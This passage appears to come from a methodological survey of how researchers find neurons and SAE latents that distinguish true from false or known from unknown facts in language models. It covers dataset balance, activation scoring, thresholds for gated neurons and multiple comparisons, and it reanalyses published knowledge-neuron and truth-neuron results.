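Equal numbers of true and false statements make accuracy easier to interpret, but the balance also has to hold within obvious subgroups, such as statements with and without "not". If most false statements contain "not", a neuron that responds to negation will separate them from the true ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoid this by writing both true and false statements with and without "not". Their city data has 1,392 true and 1,358 false statements without "not", and 1,376 true and 1,374 false ones with it. This problem is more likely when false answers are made by editing true ones. In ReFACT, 527 of the 1,001 edits reverse a claim, and if many of them do so by adding "not", a classifier could identify some of the false answers by counting negations.

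The benchmark also needs to be balanced across relations, because otherwise a result may apply only to the one or two relations with the most facts. Derogar Odolou and colleagues built 4,000 pairs and allowed no relation to supply more than 10% of the data.

Researchers usually choose neurons or train a probe on one part of the data and test on another. All versions of a fact have to go in the same part. If each fact has eight wordings and a random 80% of the sentences go in the training set, almost every test sentence will have another wording of the same fact in the training set, and a probe can succeed by memorizing the label for each fact. If accuracy drops sharply when whole facts are held out, the earlier result came partly from this memorization.

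Swapping creates a less obvious link, because each false statement combines the subject of one fact with the object of another. If Kenya's false answer is Kampala, a probe trained on the true statement about Uganda already has half of the Kenyan statement in its training data. Derogar Odolou and colleagues put any of their own matched pairs that share a fact in the same part of the data.

Holding out whole relations is a stricter test. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so their classifier couldn't rely on what true statements about a single topic, such as cities, have in common. One can also hold out a whole benchmark. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, trained detectors on TruthfulQA, ReFACT and a third benchmark, and found that the detectors didn't transfer well between benchmarks. That could be because each detector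 had learned how its benchmark's false answers were made, or because the benchmarks differ in subject and length.

### Ten capitals, worked through

Suppose a researcher starts with ten triples for the relation "capital": (Tanzania, Dodoma), (Kenya, Nairobi), (Uganda, Kampala), (Zambia, Lusaka), (Ghana, Accra), (Senegal, Dakar), (Angola, Luanda), (Namibia, Windhoek), (South Africa, Pretoria) and (Burundi, Gitega).

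The researcher has to remove South Africa because it has three capitals, so the answer "Cape Town" isn't simply wrong. The researcher also removes Burundi, which moved its capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019, because much of a model's training text may still name Bujumbura. That leaves eight facts, four for training and four for testing.

The researcher wants near distractors, so they first try another city in the same country. For Tanzania, this gives Dar es Salaam, which fails the check for answers that are also true because it used to be the capital. Such answers are easy to choose by accident. Chen and colleagues use Dar es Salaam as the wrong answer in their experiment, but in an example in their introduction, it is the stored fact, which an edit then changes to Dodoma.

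The other seven cities pass that check, but the set as a whole fails the answer-only test. Only the true answers are national capitals, so anyone with a list of capitals could label the answers without seeing the countries. The researcher therefore makes the false answers by shuffling the true ones among the countries, separately within the training and test sets.

| Set | Country | True answer | First false answer | Final false answer |
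|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tanzania | Dodoma | Dar es Salaam (former capital) | Nairobi |
| Training | Kenya | Nairobi | Kisumu | Kampala |
| Training | Uganda | Kampala | Gulu | Lusaka |
| Training | Zambia | Lusaka | Kitwe | Dodoma |
| Test | Ghana | Accra | Tamale | Dakar |
| Test | Senegal | Dakar | Thiès | Luanda |
| Test | Angola | Luanda | Lobito | Windhoek |
| Test | Namibia | Windhoek | Walvis Bay | Accra |

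The eight facts give 16 statements, half of them true. Within each set, every country and every capital appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so neither the question nor the answer predicts the label by itself. Shuffling all eight capitals together would have upset this balance. If Nairobi appeared in the training set only as a true answer, its one appearance in the test set would be as a false answer, and a probe that had memorised "Nairobi, true" would score below chance. If the researcher adds a second wording, each country's new statements go in the same set as its old ones.

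The drawback is that the final false answers are less tempting. A model is much less likely to confuse Tanzania's capital with Nairobi than with Dar es Salaam. One way to get more tempting false answers that still pass the answer-only test is to add a second relation that swaps the true and false answers. Rabat is the capital of Morocco and Casablanca is its largest city, so each city is the true answer to one question and the false answer to the other.

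### False in the world and false for the model

All these labels describe the world, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that researchers too often treat them as labels for what a model has learned. They define a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports it strongly enough to pass a threshold, and false for the model if its negation gets that support. If neither does, the statement is neither true nor false for the model. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but for a model that never encountered Bissau in training, it is neither true nor false, like the statements about invented cities.

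The usual remedy is to keep only facts the model knows. Li and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) studied the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model using only True-False statements that the 7-billion-parameter version judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. The larger model probably knows these facts too, but this filter favours easy ones.

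A filter with two options lets many lucky guesses through. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B chose the right TruthfulQA answer 65.7% of the time. By the earlier correction for guessing, it knew 31% of the answers, so more than half of the questions that passed would be lucky guesses. The real share is probably lower, because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions and some wrong choices are not blind guesses. Asking each question twice, with the answers swapped, and requiring both responses to be right would help. A model that always picks "A" would fail every time, and one that guesses afresh each time would pass a quarter of the time instead of half.

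If researchers filter out every fact the model doesn't know, they also lose the ability to distinguish a neuron that responds to truth from one that responds when the text matches the model's own answer. Facts the model has learned wrongly can separate the two, so researchers should keep them in their own group instead of deleting them. Natural examples may be scarce, and a later section covers models deliberately trained to accept false facts.

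Facts that have changed since training also need their own group. According to *HalluLens*, an answer that agrees with the training data but has since become outdated shouldn't count as a hallucination. For example, a model that names Bujumbura as Burundi's capital may be correctly recalling what it learned. The researcher should record when each fact was last true and compare that date with the end of the model's training data. If the fact changed after the training data ends, the model could only have learned the old answer. If it changed earlier, the training data probably contains both answers, and the researcher can only tell which one the model favours from its replies.

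## Recording activations and turning them into a rate

A researcher runs the model on the questions and answers and saves its activations. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 9,216 neurons each, so it computes about 240,000 neuron activations at every token. The researcher has to decide which tokens and units to read, and how to reduce the saved activations to one score per unit.

### Where to read

Most studies read the last token of the subject's name, the last token of the prompt, or the tokens of the answer.

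At the last token of the name, the activations can depend only on the name and the text before it. At "Tanzania", they are therefore the same in "Tanzania's capital is" as in "Tanzania's president is". When the relation comes after the name, as in these examples, a difference at this position can show whether the model recognises the name, but not whether it can recall the particular fact. In "The capital of Tanzania is", the relation ("capital") comes before the name, so the activations there can depend on it too. This position suits the main experiment of Ferrando and colleagues, who labelled whole names rather than single facts.

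At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the full question and is about to produce the first token of its answer. In a chat model, this last token is usually part of the template that follows the user's question. A detector that uses the activations at this token can flag a likely error before the model writes anything. However, these activations are the same for every answer sampled from that prompt. If the model answers "Dodoma" six times and "Dar es Salaam" four times, the activations can't distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. At most, they can indicate how likely the model is to answer the question correctly.

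Studies that supply true and false answers therefore have to record activations at the answer tokens. Gao and colleagues also do this, but with replies the model generates itself. Most words in a reply such as "The answer is Dodoma" carry no factual claim, so they had GPT-4o mark the words that do. Derogar Odolou and colleagues point out that this marking step requires running a language model again every time someone uses the detector.

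Another drawback of using answer tokens is that correct and incorrect answers contain different words. A neuron that responds to the word "Dar" will differ between "Dodoma" and "Dar es Salaam" regardless of whether the model encodes the correct answer. It is also easy to record at the wrong position, because the model predicts each token at the position before it. The activations that led to "Dodoma" are at "is", while those at "Dodoma" come from processing the word as input. A researcher studying how the model produced its answer needs the activations from the earlier position.

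A probe's performance depends on the token position where activations are recorded. Derogar Odolou and colleagues trained probes on the final layer of three models, using two kinds of probe, two kinds of activation and two benchmarks. In all 24 comparisons, the probe did better at the last prompt token than at the end of the reply. For example, a linear probe on Mistral-7B's residual stream had an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.762 at the end of the prompt and 0.679 at the end of the reply. The end of a reply can come well after the answer, so this result isn't evidence against reading activations at the answer tokens.

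Some researchers average over many tokens instead. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, and averaged each neuron's output over the whole prompt. This suits a relation, which several words may express together, but it suits a single fact less well because averaging can hide a strong response on one token. A neuron with a value of 6 on one token and 0 on eleven others averages only 0.5, and one that is strongly positive on one token and strongly negative on another may average zero.

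### Neurons, SAE latents or the residual stream

The residual stream holds everything that the attention and feed-forward layers have added so far. Researchers usually read it as a whole, with a probe, because the model's design doesn't give the stream's individual numbers separate meanings. But a probe doesn't identify a part of the model that one could describe or count.

Neurons are parts of the model itself, and a researcher can switch one off without rebuilding anything. Researchers don't always define "neuron" the same way. Liu and colleagues count every output of the three weight matrices in a feed-forward layer, which gives 835,584 neurons in Llama 2 7B. The definition used here includes only the values that multiply an output vector, which gives 352,256.

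SAE latents come from a second network that someone has to train for each model and layer. Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers in Gemma 2B IT using an SAE for only one of the model's 18 layers. An SAE also reproduces the original activations imperfectly, so it can miss something that a probe would find.

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) provides some of the most direct evidence for preferring latents to neurons when studying facts. Chen, Cao and colleagues selected latents and neurons associated with facts in ParaRel and switched them off in Gemma 2 2B. The probability of the correct answer fell by 85% when they switched off latents from the residual stream and by 45% when they switched off neurons. They then gave the model sets of 2,591 facts, with the share drawn from five chosen relations ranging between 0% and 100%. The latents for those relations were strongly active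 on related facts and inactive on unrelated ones, while the neurons showed no such separation.

The comparison is slightly uneven because Chen and colleagues chose the latents by how active they were, but chose the neurons with a method for locating knowledge neurons. They also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction when switching off a latent, so some of the fall in probability may come from reconstruction errors. Latents taken from the feed-forward activations are the closest match to neurons, and switching them off lowered the probability by 73%.

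Work from 2026 makes a stronger case for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts.

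*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. It reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. It also reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

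These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because a neuron can respond to unrelated subjects and still have one clear effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron would still be a poor detector of correct answers, because adding "John" helps only when the answer is John and otherwise hurts. Evidence that neurons are easy to describe therefore doesn't show that any of them separates known facts from guesses.

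### The rate and its margin of error

Ferrando and colleagues compute each latent's activation rates with a threshold of zero, then subtract one class's rate from the other's:

separation score = rate on known − rate on unknown

The score runs from −1 to 1. To find latents for unknown names, they reverse the subtraction.

Suppose a latent is active on 340 of 400 known facts and 60 of 400 unknown ones. The rates are 0.85 and 0.15, and the score is 0.70. With rates f₁ and f₂ measured on n₁ and n₂ examples, the standard error of the score is

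√(f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + f₂(1 − f₂)/n₂)

which here is about 0.025. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or from about 0.65 to 0.75. A detector that uses only whether this latent is on would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.70)/2, or 0.85.

The interval is valid only if the examples are independent. If the 400 examples in each class are 100 facts, each in four wordings, and the latent responds to all four in the same way, there are only 100 independent observations per class. The correct interval is then twice as wide, from about 0.60 to 0.80.

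### Equal rates, different levels

A rate doesn't measure how strongly a latent is active. Suppose a second latent is active on 340 of the 400 facts in each class. Its average value, counting the zeros, is 6 on known facts and 4 on unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 3 in each class. Its separation score is zero because the two rates are equal, even though its values clearly differ between the classes.

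Ferrando and colleagues use a t-statistic for such cases:

t = (mean on correct − mean on incorrect) / √(variance on correct/n₁ + variance on incorrect/n₂)

For the second latent, with known and unknown facts as the two classes, this is 2/√(9/400 + 9/400), or about 9.4. They chose this measure to compare right and wrong answers because a model may be somewhat uncertain even when it recalls a fact correctly. A latent for uncertainty might then be active in both groups but at different levels.

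A large t-statistic doesn't mean that the classes are far apart, because it grows with the number of examples. With four times as many facts and the same averages, t would be about 19. The second latent's values overlap a lot between the two classes. If they were roughly bell-shaped, a random known fact would have a higher value than a random fact from the other class only about 68% of the time. For the first latent, the figure is 85%, with ties split evenly. The t-statistic is useful for ranking latents measured on the same data, but researchers should also report AUROC or the averages.

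Raising the threshold can also reveal a difference in how strongly a latent activates. If the second latent exceeds 5 on 300 known facts and 150 unknown ones, its rates at that threshold are 75% and 37.5%, and its score is 0.375.

### Why zero means less for a neuron

Ferrando and colleagues use SAEs with a JumpReLU function, which sets a latent to exactly zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, so "above zero" has a clear meaning. The threshold depends on how the SAE was trained, including how heavily the training penalised active latents, so a different SAE for the same layer could give different rates.

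A neuron in most current models has no such off state. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use gated layers, in which each neuron takes two readings of the incoming vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation as

activation = Swish(g) × u

where g is the gate reading, u is the other reading, and Swish(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)). For large positive g, Swish is close to g. For large negative g it is close to zero, and for small negative g it is slightly negative. Gemma models use a similar function. Five pairs of readings show what this does to a count of activations above zero:

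| Gate reading g | Other reading u | Activation | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | Yes |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | No |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 | No |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| −6 | −3 | 0.04 | Yes |

A count of positive activations includes 0.04, which has almost no effect, and leaves out −11.8, which has as large an effect as 11.8. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. The gate of the neuron that adds "John" is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the count would miss the cases where it adds "John".

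The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both the weights that produce u and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. Two models could therefore behave identically even though the same neuron counts as active on 90% of examples in one and 10% in the other. The researcher should count large positive and large negative activations separately, or use the absolute value.

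The threshold for counting an activation as large can reverse a result. Suppose a neuron's activation exceeds 0.1 in absolute value on 90% of known facts and 95% of unknown ones, but exceeds 2 on 40% of known facts and 10% of unknown ones. Its separation score is −0.05 at the low threshold and 0.30 at the high one.

One way to choose a threshold is to measure how much activity the model can lose before its performance drops. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) measured the length of the vector that each neuron adds to its layer's output. In Llama 2 7B, ignoring the 70% of neurons with the smallest contributions lowered benchmark performance by about 1%, while ignoring 95% lowered it by more than 5%. They limit the combined size of the ignored contributions, relative to the layer's output, and find the highest threshold that stays within that limit. *Sparsing Law* (2024) instead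 limits the loss in the model's performance, with 1% as its preferred limit.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) from Goodfire studied a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its feed-forward blocks on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. They found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which suggests using those percentiles as thresholds.

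Other models may need a lower threshold. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token (about 14,000), and the largest had to keep 21.5% (about 286,000). Including a block that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched raised the share in the model they studied from 8% to about 18%. A threshold that keeps only the top few percent could therefore discard activity that a model uses. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons and prefers to consider each neuron's own range.

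It is safer to choose a threshold using ordinary text before looking at the labels, and to report the score at several thresholds. Liu and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold by using every observed value of a neuron as a cutoff. At each cutoff, precision is the share of examples above it that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of the target class that lies above it. Average precision summarises precision and recall across all the cutoffs. Random values would score about 0.2 in their data, because they used four negative examples for every positive one. Only neurons with higher values on the target class score high, so finding neurons with lower values requires repeating the calculation with the signs reversed.

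### How much a neuron contributes

A neuron can have a high activation and still do very little if its output vector is short. Gao and colleagues therefore measure the length of the vector a neuron adds, divided by the length of its layer's total output. They call this CETT, a name they take from Zhang and colleagues, who apply it to all the neurons below a threshold together. For a neuron with activation z and output vector w,

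CETT = |z| × length of w / length of the layer's output

If the layer's output has length 40, a neuron with activation 3 and an output vector of length 2 has a CETT of 6/40, or 0.15. A neuron with activation 10 and an output vector of length 0.1 has a CETT of 0.025. Gao and colleagues average this value separately over the answer tokens and the other tokens to check whether a neuron is influential specifically during the answer.

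CETT is only loosely a share, because neurons can cancel one another. If one neuron adds 10 units in some direction and another subtracts 9, the total is 1 and their CETT values are 10 and 9. A neuron's CETT can also rise when its own activation stays the same and the rest of the layer's output shrinks, so a higher CETT on wrong answers might reflect a change in other neurons. CETT also ignores sign, so it doesn't distinguish a neuron that adds its output vector on right answers from one that subtracts it equally strongly on wrong ones.

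Derogar Odolou and colleagues compare averages between the two classes directly. For each example, they take the difference between the neuron's activation and its gate reading,

δ = z − g

and then compute

NeuroActiSep score = |mean δ on hallucinated − mean δ on truthful| × length of w

If the means are 1.2 and 0.7 and the output vector has length 2, the score is 1.0. Subtracting g gave a better AUROC than subtracting u or g × u for Mistral and Qwen, and came within 0.004 of the best for Llama.

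Unlike a t-statistic, this score isn't divided by the spread of the values, so it can favour neurons that vary a lot. It can also be high for a neuron whose output is close to zero. Suppose g averages −5 on hallucinated answers and −3 on truthful ones. The gate is nearly closed in both cases, so z is close to zero, but δ is about 5 for hallucinated answers and 3 for truthful ones. This difference comes from the neuron's input, and the neuron's effect on the residual stream barely changes. The difference may be fine for predicting errors, but it is weak evidence that the neuron is more active on one class.

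### Choosing the best of many

With an SAE of 16,384 latents at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, a researcher searches about 426,000 latents, and some will separate the classes by luck. Suppose every latent is on half the time, whether or not the fact is known. With n facts per class, the standard deviation of each separation score is √(0.5/n), which is 0.035 for 400 facts and 0.10 for 50. The highest of 426,000 independent random values is typically about 4.7 standard deviations above the average. By luck alone, the best latent would score about 0.17 with 400 facts per class and about 0.47 with 50.

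The same search would produce a t-statistic of about 4.7 by chance, which would be overwhelming evidence for a single latent chosen in advance. Chance scores are highest for latents that are on for half the examples. For latents that are on for only 1% of examples, the highest score expected by chance with 400 facts is about 0.03. A score of 0.70 with 400 facts per class is far higher than chance would produce.

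Adding examples lowers the best score expected by chance much more than narrowing the search does. With 400 facts, trying three positions and five thresholds for every latent would multiply the number of comparisons by 15 but raise that score only from about 0.17 to 0.18. Real latents aren't independent, so it is more reliable to estimate the chance level by shuffling the known and unknown labels, repeating the entire search, and recording the best score. Doing this many times gives the range of best scores to expect when the latents are unrelated to the labels.

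The standard remedy is to choose latents on one part of the data and measure them on another. Ferrando and colleagues split their names into training (50%), validation (10%) and test (40%) sets. With 800 names per class, 400 are for training and 320 for testing. A latent that scored 0.17 by chance in training would score zero on average in the test set, with 95% of scores between about −0.08 and 0.08. A useful latent will usually also score a little lower in the test set than in training, because the search tends to select latents whose training scores were raised by chance.

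Derogar Odolou and colleagues go further and choose neurons on one benchmark, then use them on others. They split their CounterFact data into three folds, rank the neurons three times, leaving out a different fold each time, and prefer neurons that rank highly in several rankings. They then train classifiers on the same neurons for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They also compare the chosen neurons with random sets of the same size, which did about as well on CounterFact. Testing on held-out data alone wouldn't have revealed this, because a set of neurons can predict errors on new questions without being any better than other neurons.

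Held-out data also can't remove a flaw that both parts share. If the known players in a dataset mostly have American names and the unknown ones don't, a latent for American names will do well in training and testing. To guard against this, Ferrando and colleagues calculate the separation score for players, films, cities and songs separately, and rank each latent by its lowest score. Consider two made-up latents:

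| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Latent A has the higher average, but the rule selects B because B works for every type. Using the minimum also makes chance findings less likely, since a latent would have to score well by chance on all four types. With 400 known and 400 unknown names of each type, the best minimum score by chance among 426,000 latents would be about 0.06, compared with 0.17 for a single type.

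Ferrando and colleagues also drop any latent that is active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, so that the remaining latents are specific to names. A latent that responds to how often a name appears in the training text could still pass all of these checks, because the names of well-known players, films, cities and songs all appear often.

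## Testing true against swapped answers with knowledge neurons

Researchers choose knowledge neurons by how much each one raises the probability of the correct answer, because a very active neuron may have almost no effect on the answer. They can then test whether these neurons are more active when a sentence contains the true answer than when it contains a swapped one.

### Integrated gradients

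Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term "knowledge neuron" and measured each neuron's effect with a method called integrated gradients. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The capital of Tanzania is" and records the neuron's normal activation. The researcher then sets the neuron to zero and raises it back to normal in small steps. At each step, they compute the gradient, which is how fast the probability of "Dodoma" changes as the activation rises. The score is

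attribution = normal activation × average gradient over the steps

Suppose the normal activation is 3 and the gradients at four steps are 0.02, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04 (Dai and colleagues used 20 steps). The average gradient is 0.05, so the attribution is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The neuron raises the probability of "Dodoma" by about 15 percentage points, for example from 25% to 40%.

The steps matter because the neuron's effect may level off by the time it reaches its normal activation. If the last gradient were zero, a researcher who looked only at the normal activation would conclude that the neuron does nothing, but the other three steps would still give an attribution of 0.12.

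When only one neuron changes, the exact attribution equals the drop in probability from switching that neuron off. When all the neurons in a layer change together, their scores add up to the layer's total effect, so each score is a share of that total. In both cases the formula contains only a prompt and the probability of a word, so it isn't specific to facts.

### About four neurons per fact

Dai and colleagues applied the method to BERT, using 27,738 ParaRel facts with about nine wordings each. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons selected for most wordings of the fact, reasoning that this would remove neurons tied to a particular phrasing.

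This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This number is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 40% would fall to about 28%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose the most active neurons, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them also lowered it slightly. Part of this gap is expected, because attribution selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Even so, the most active neurons can have almost no effect on the answer.

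Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Some of a fact's neurons therefore seem to be associated with its relation, or with an answer that several subjects share.

Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' average activation on web texts they collected. It was 0.485 on texts that mention both the subject and the object, with the object masked, and 0.019 on texts that mention the subject, with a random word masked. This doesn't compare true answers with false ones, because the masked word is the object only in the first kind of text. A neuron that simply promotes the word "Dublin" would show the same difference.

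### Using the neurons to check facts

Chen and colleagues (2023) used pairs of "degenerate" knowledge neurons to compare true answers with false ones. Suppressing either neuron of a pair barely changes the probability of the correct answer, but suppressing both lowers it sharply. Chen and colleagues also changed the starting point for attribution from zero to the neuron's activation when a neutral token replaces a word of the prompt.

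For each relation in mLAMA, they split the facts into two parts. They used the first part to find degenerate neurons and kept those that appeared often enough. They then gave the model the queries from the second part, each with its true object or a random one from the same relation, and averaged the activations of the kept neurons. They labelled a statement true if the average exceeded a threshold. As a baseline, they had the model judge the statements directly.

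The split is necessary because attribution requires the correct answer, which a fact checker doesn't have. But it means that neurons found using facts about Kenya, Ghana and other countries must indicate whether Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania. A neuron that responds to the topic of capitals would be equally active for Dodoma and Dar es Salaam. The neurons would have to respond to something more general, such as whether the object matches the model's prediction.

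Chen and colleagues report precision (the share of statements labelled true that are true), recall (the share of true statements labelled true) and F1, which combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Language | Model | Direct: precision | Recall | F1 | Neurons: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | m-BERT | 0.222 | 0.986 | 0.362 | 0.493 | 0.599 | 0.541 |
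| English | m-GPT | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.311 | 0.709 | 0.433 |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.870 | 0.524 | 0.654 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 0.0002 | 1.000 | 0.0004 | 0.966 | 0.511 | 0.669 |
| English | BERT | 0.301 | 0.983 | 0.460 | 0.504 | 0.571 | 0.535 |
| English | GPT-2 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.315 | 0.608 | 0.415 |

They conclude that the neurons help models detect wrong facts. Their largest reported gain, 167,150% for m-GPT in Chinese, is so large because the baseline F1 is only 0.0004.

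### What share of the statements was true?

If half the statements are true, labelling all of them true gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Five of the six results for neurons fall below this F1, and the sixth, 0.669, is barely above it.

F1 is a harsh measure here because it gives no credit for correctly labelling false statements. On a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, the neurons' accuracy in Chinese would be about 72% for m-BERT and 75% for m-GPT, compared with 50% for always answering "true". In English, the accuracy for m-BERT would be 49%, which is no better than guessing.

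But some of these sets can't have been balanced. Chen and colleagues don't state the share of true statements, and neither does the README for the code that heng840 released as *AMIG*. The table does limit what it could be. Precision is lowest when a method labels every false statement true, so for a precision P and a recall R,

share of true statements ≤ P / (P + R(1 − P))

For the neurons of m-GPT in English, at most 39% of the statements could be true, which rules out an even split between true and false. The baselines give much lower limits. When recall is 1, the limit equals the precision, so at most 1% of the statements for m-GPT could be true in English, and at most 0.02% in Chinese.

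A ratio of one true statement in 5,000 is hard to believe. A recall of 0.511 is possible only with at least 45 true statements, so at that ratio the whole Chinese test set would need well over 100,000 statements. The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts, or about 68,000 statements if each fact appears once with a true object and once with a false one.

The baselines are also hard to reconcile with one another. Chen and colleagues say recall is high because the models often judge statements correct. If a model always does this, its precision equals the share of statements that are true, regardless of the model. But in Chinese, the baseline precision is 0.010 for m-BERT and 0.0002 for m-GPT.

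The baseline's "precision" may be the share of questions for which the model produces the right object. BERT's 0.301 is close to the 32.3% that BERT-large scored on LAMA, and m-GPT may almost never produce the exact Chinese object. This is a guess, but if it is right, the baseline measures how well the models recall facts rather than how well they judge statements, and the reported gains mean very little.

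The published figures also don't show how well the neurons separate true statements from false ones, because that depends on the share of statements that were true. For m-GPT in English, the neurons labelled 70.9% of true statements true. If 31.1% of the statements were true, they also labelled 70.9% of the false ones true, so their labels carried no information. If only 1% were true, they labelled 1.6% of the false ones true, which would be an excellent result.

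### The 2024 follow-up

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, repeated the test with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They used facts tied to dates, such as which team an athlete plays for, and allowed degenerate groups of any size. They chose neurons in two ways, once using other facts with the same relation, as before, and once using the tested fact itself and its true answer.

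| Neurons chosen from | Type | GPT-2: precision | Recall | F1 | Llama 2: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts | Knowledge neurons | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 | 0.468 |
| Other facts | Degenerate | 0.497 | 0.520 | 0.508 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| The tested fact | Knowledge neurons | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.618 | 0.568 | 0.741 | 0.643 |
| The tested fact | Degenerate | 0.549 | 0.848 | 0.667 | 0.530 | 0.955 | 0.682 |
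| None (direct judgement) | – | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The follow-up doesn't give the share of true statements either, but these figures are consistent with half being true. If so, the neurons chosen from other facts did no better than chance.

The neurons chosen from the tested fact did slightly better. On a balanced set, the degenerate neurons would be right 58% of the time for GPT-2 and 55% for Llama 2. Ordinary knowledge neurons would be right 61% and 59% of the time, despite their lower F1. Chen and colleagues consider this version of the test the better guide to what the neurons can do. But it requires knowing the true answer in advance, so it can't be used to check a claim whose truth is unknown. The result may show only that neurons chosen for promoting "Dodoma" respond a little more when the sentence contains "Dodoma".

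The baseline looks wrong again, in a different way. On a balanced set, GPT-2's figures would mean that it labelled as true 1.5% of the true statements and 98.5% of the false ones. Reversing its answers would give an almost perfect fact checker, which is not plausible for GPT-2.

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, leaves out the fact-checking test. It keeps other experiments, including one in which suppressing degenerate neurons makes the models more sensitive to typing errors in the prompt. The 2023 figures are inconclusive, and the most natural reading of the 2024 figures is that there is no difference, so these tests provide no good evidence that a relation's knowledge neurons are more active on true answers than on swapped ones.

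### Truth neurons

Li and colleagues looked for neurons that support true answers across different facts. For their prompts with two lettered answers, they subtracted each neuron's attribution to the wrong letter from its attribution to the right one. A neuron that adds 0.04 to both letters, perhaps because it helps the model reply with a letter at all, scores zero. A neuron that adds 0.03 to the right letter and subtracts 0.02 from the wrong one scores 0.05.

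They used half of the TruthfulQA questions to select neurons that stood out on at least 40% of those questions. On the other half, they tested whether each neuron's average score was above zero, correcting for the number of tests. They then set the neurons that passed to zero and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, on two-option TriviaQA questions, and on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. As a control on TruthfulQA, they suppressed the same number of random neurons.

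| Model | Truth neurons | TruthfulQA, normal | Random neurons off | Truth neurons off | TriviaQA, normal → off | MMLU, normal → off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% | 63.5% → 62.9% | 62.1% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% | 58.6% → 55.2% | 51.9% → 44.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% | 60.1% → 59.5% | 50.8% → 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% | 70.2% → 62.4% | 61.3% → 53.9% |
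| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% | 63.4% → 52.1% | 45.2% → 44.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% | 59.1% → 49.9% | 58.7% → 55.7% |

Suppressing 37 neurons lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on TruthfulQA by nearly 19 points, while suppressing 37 random ones did not lower it. A small number of neurons therefore strongly affects whether the model chooses the right letter. The effect also appears on the other two benchmarks in 11 of 12 cases, though it is sometimes only half a point.

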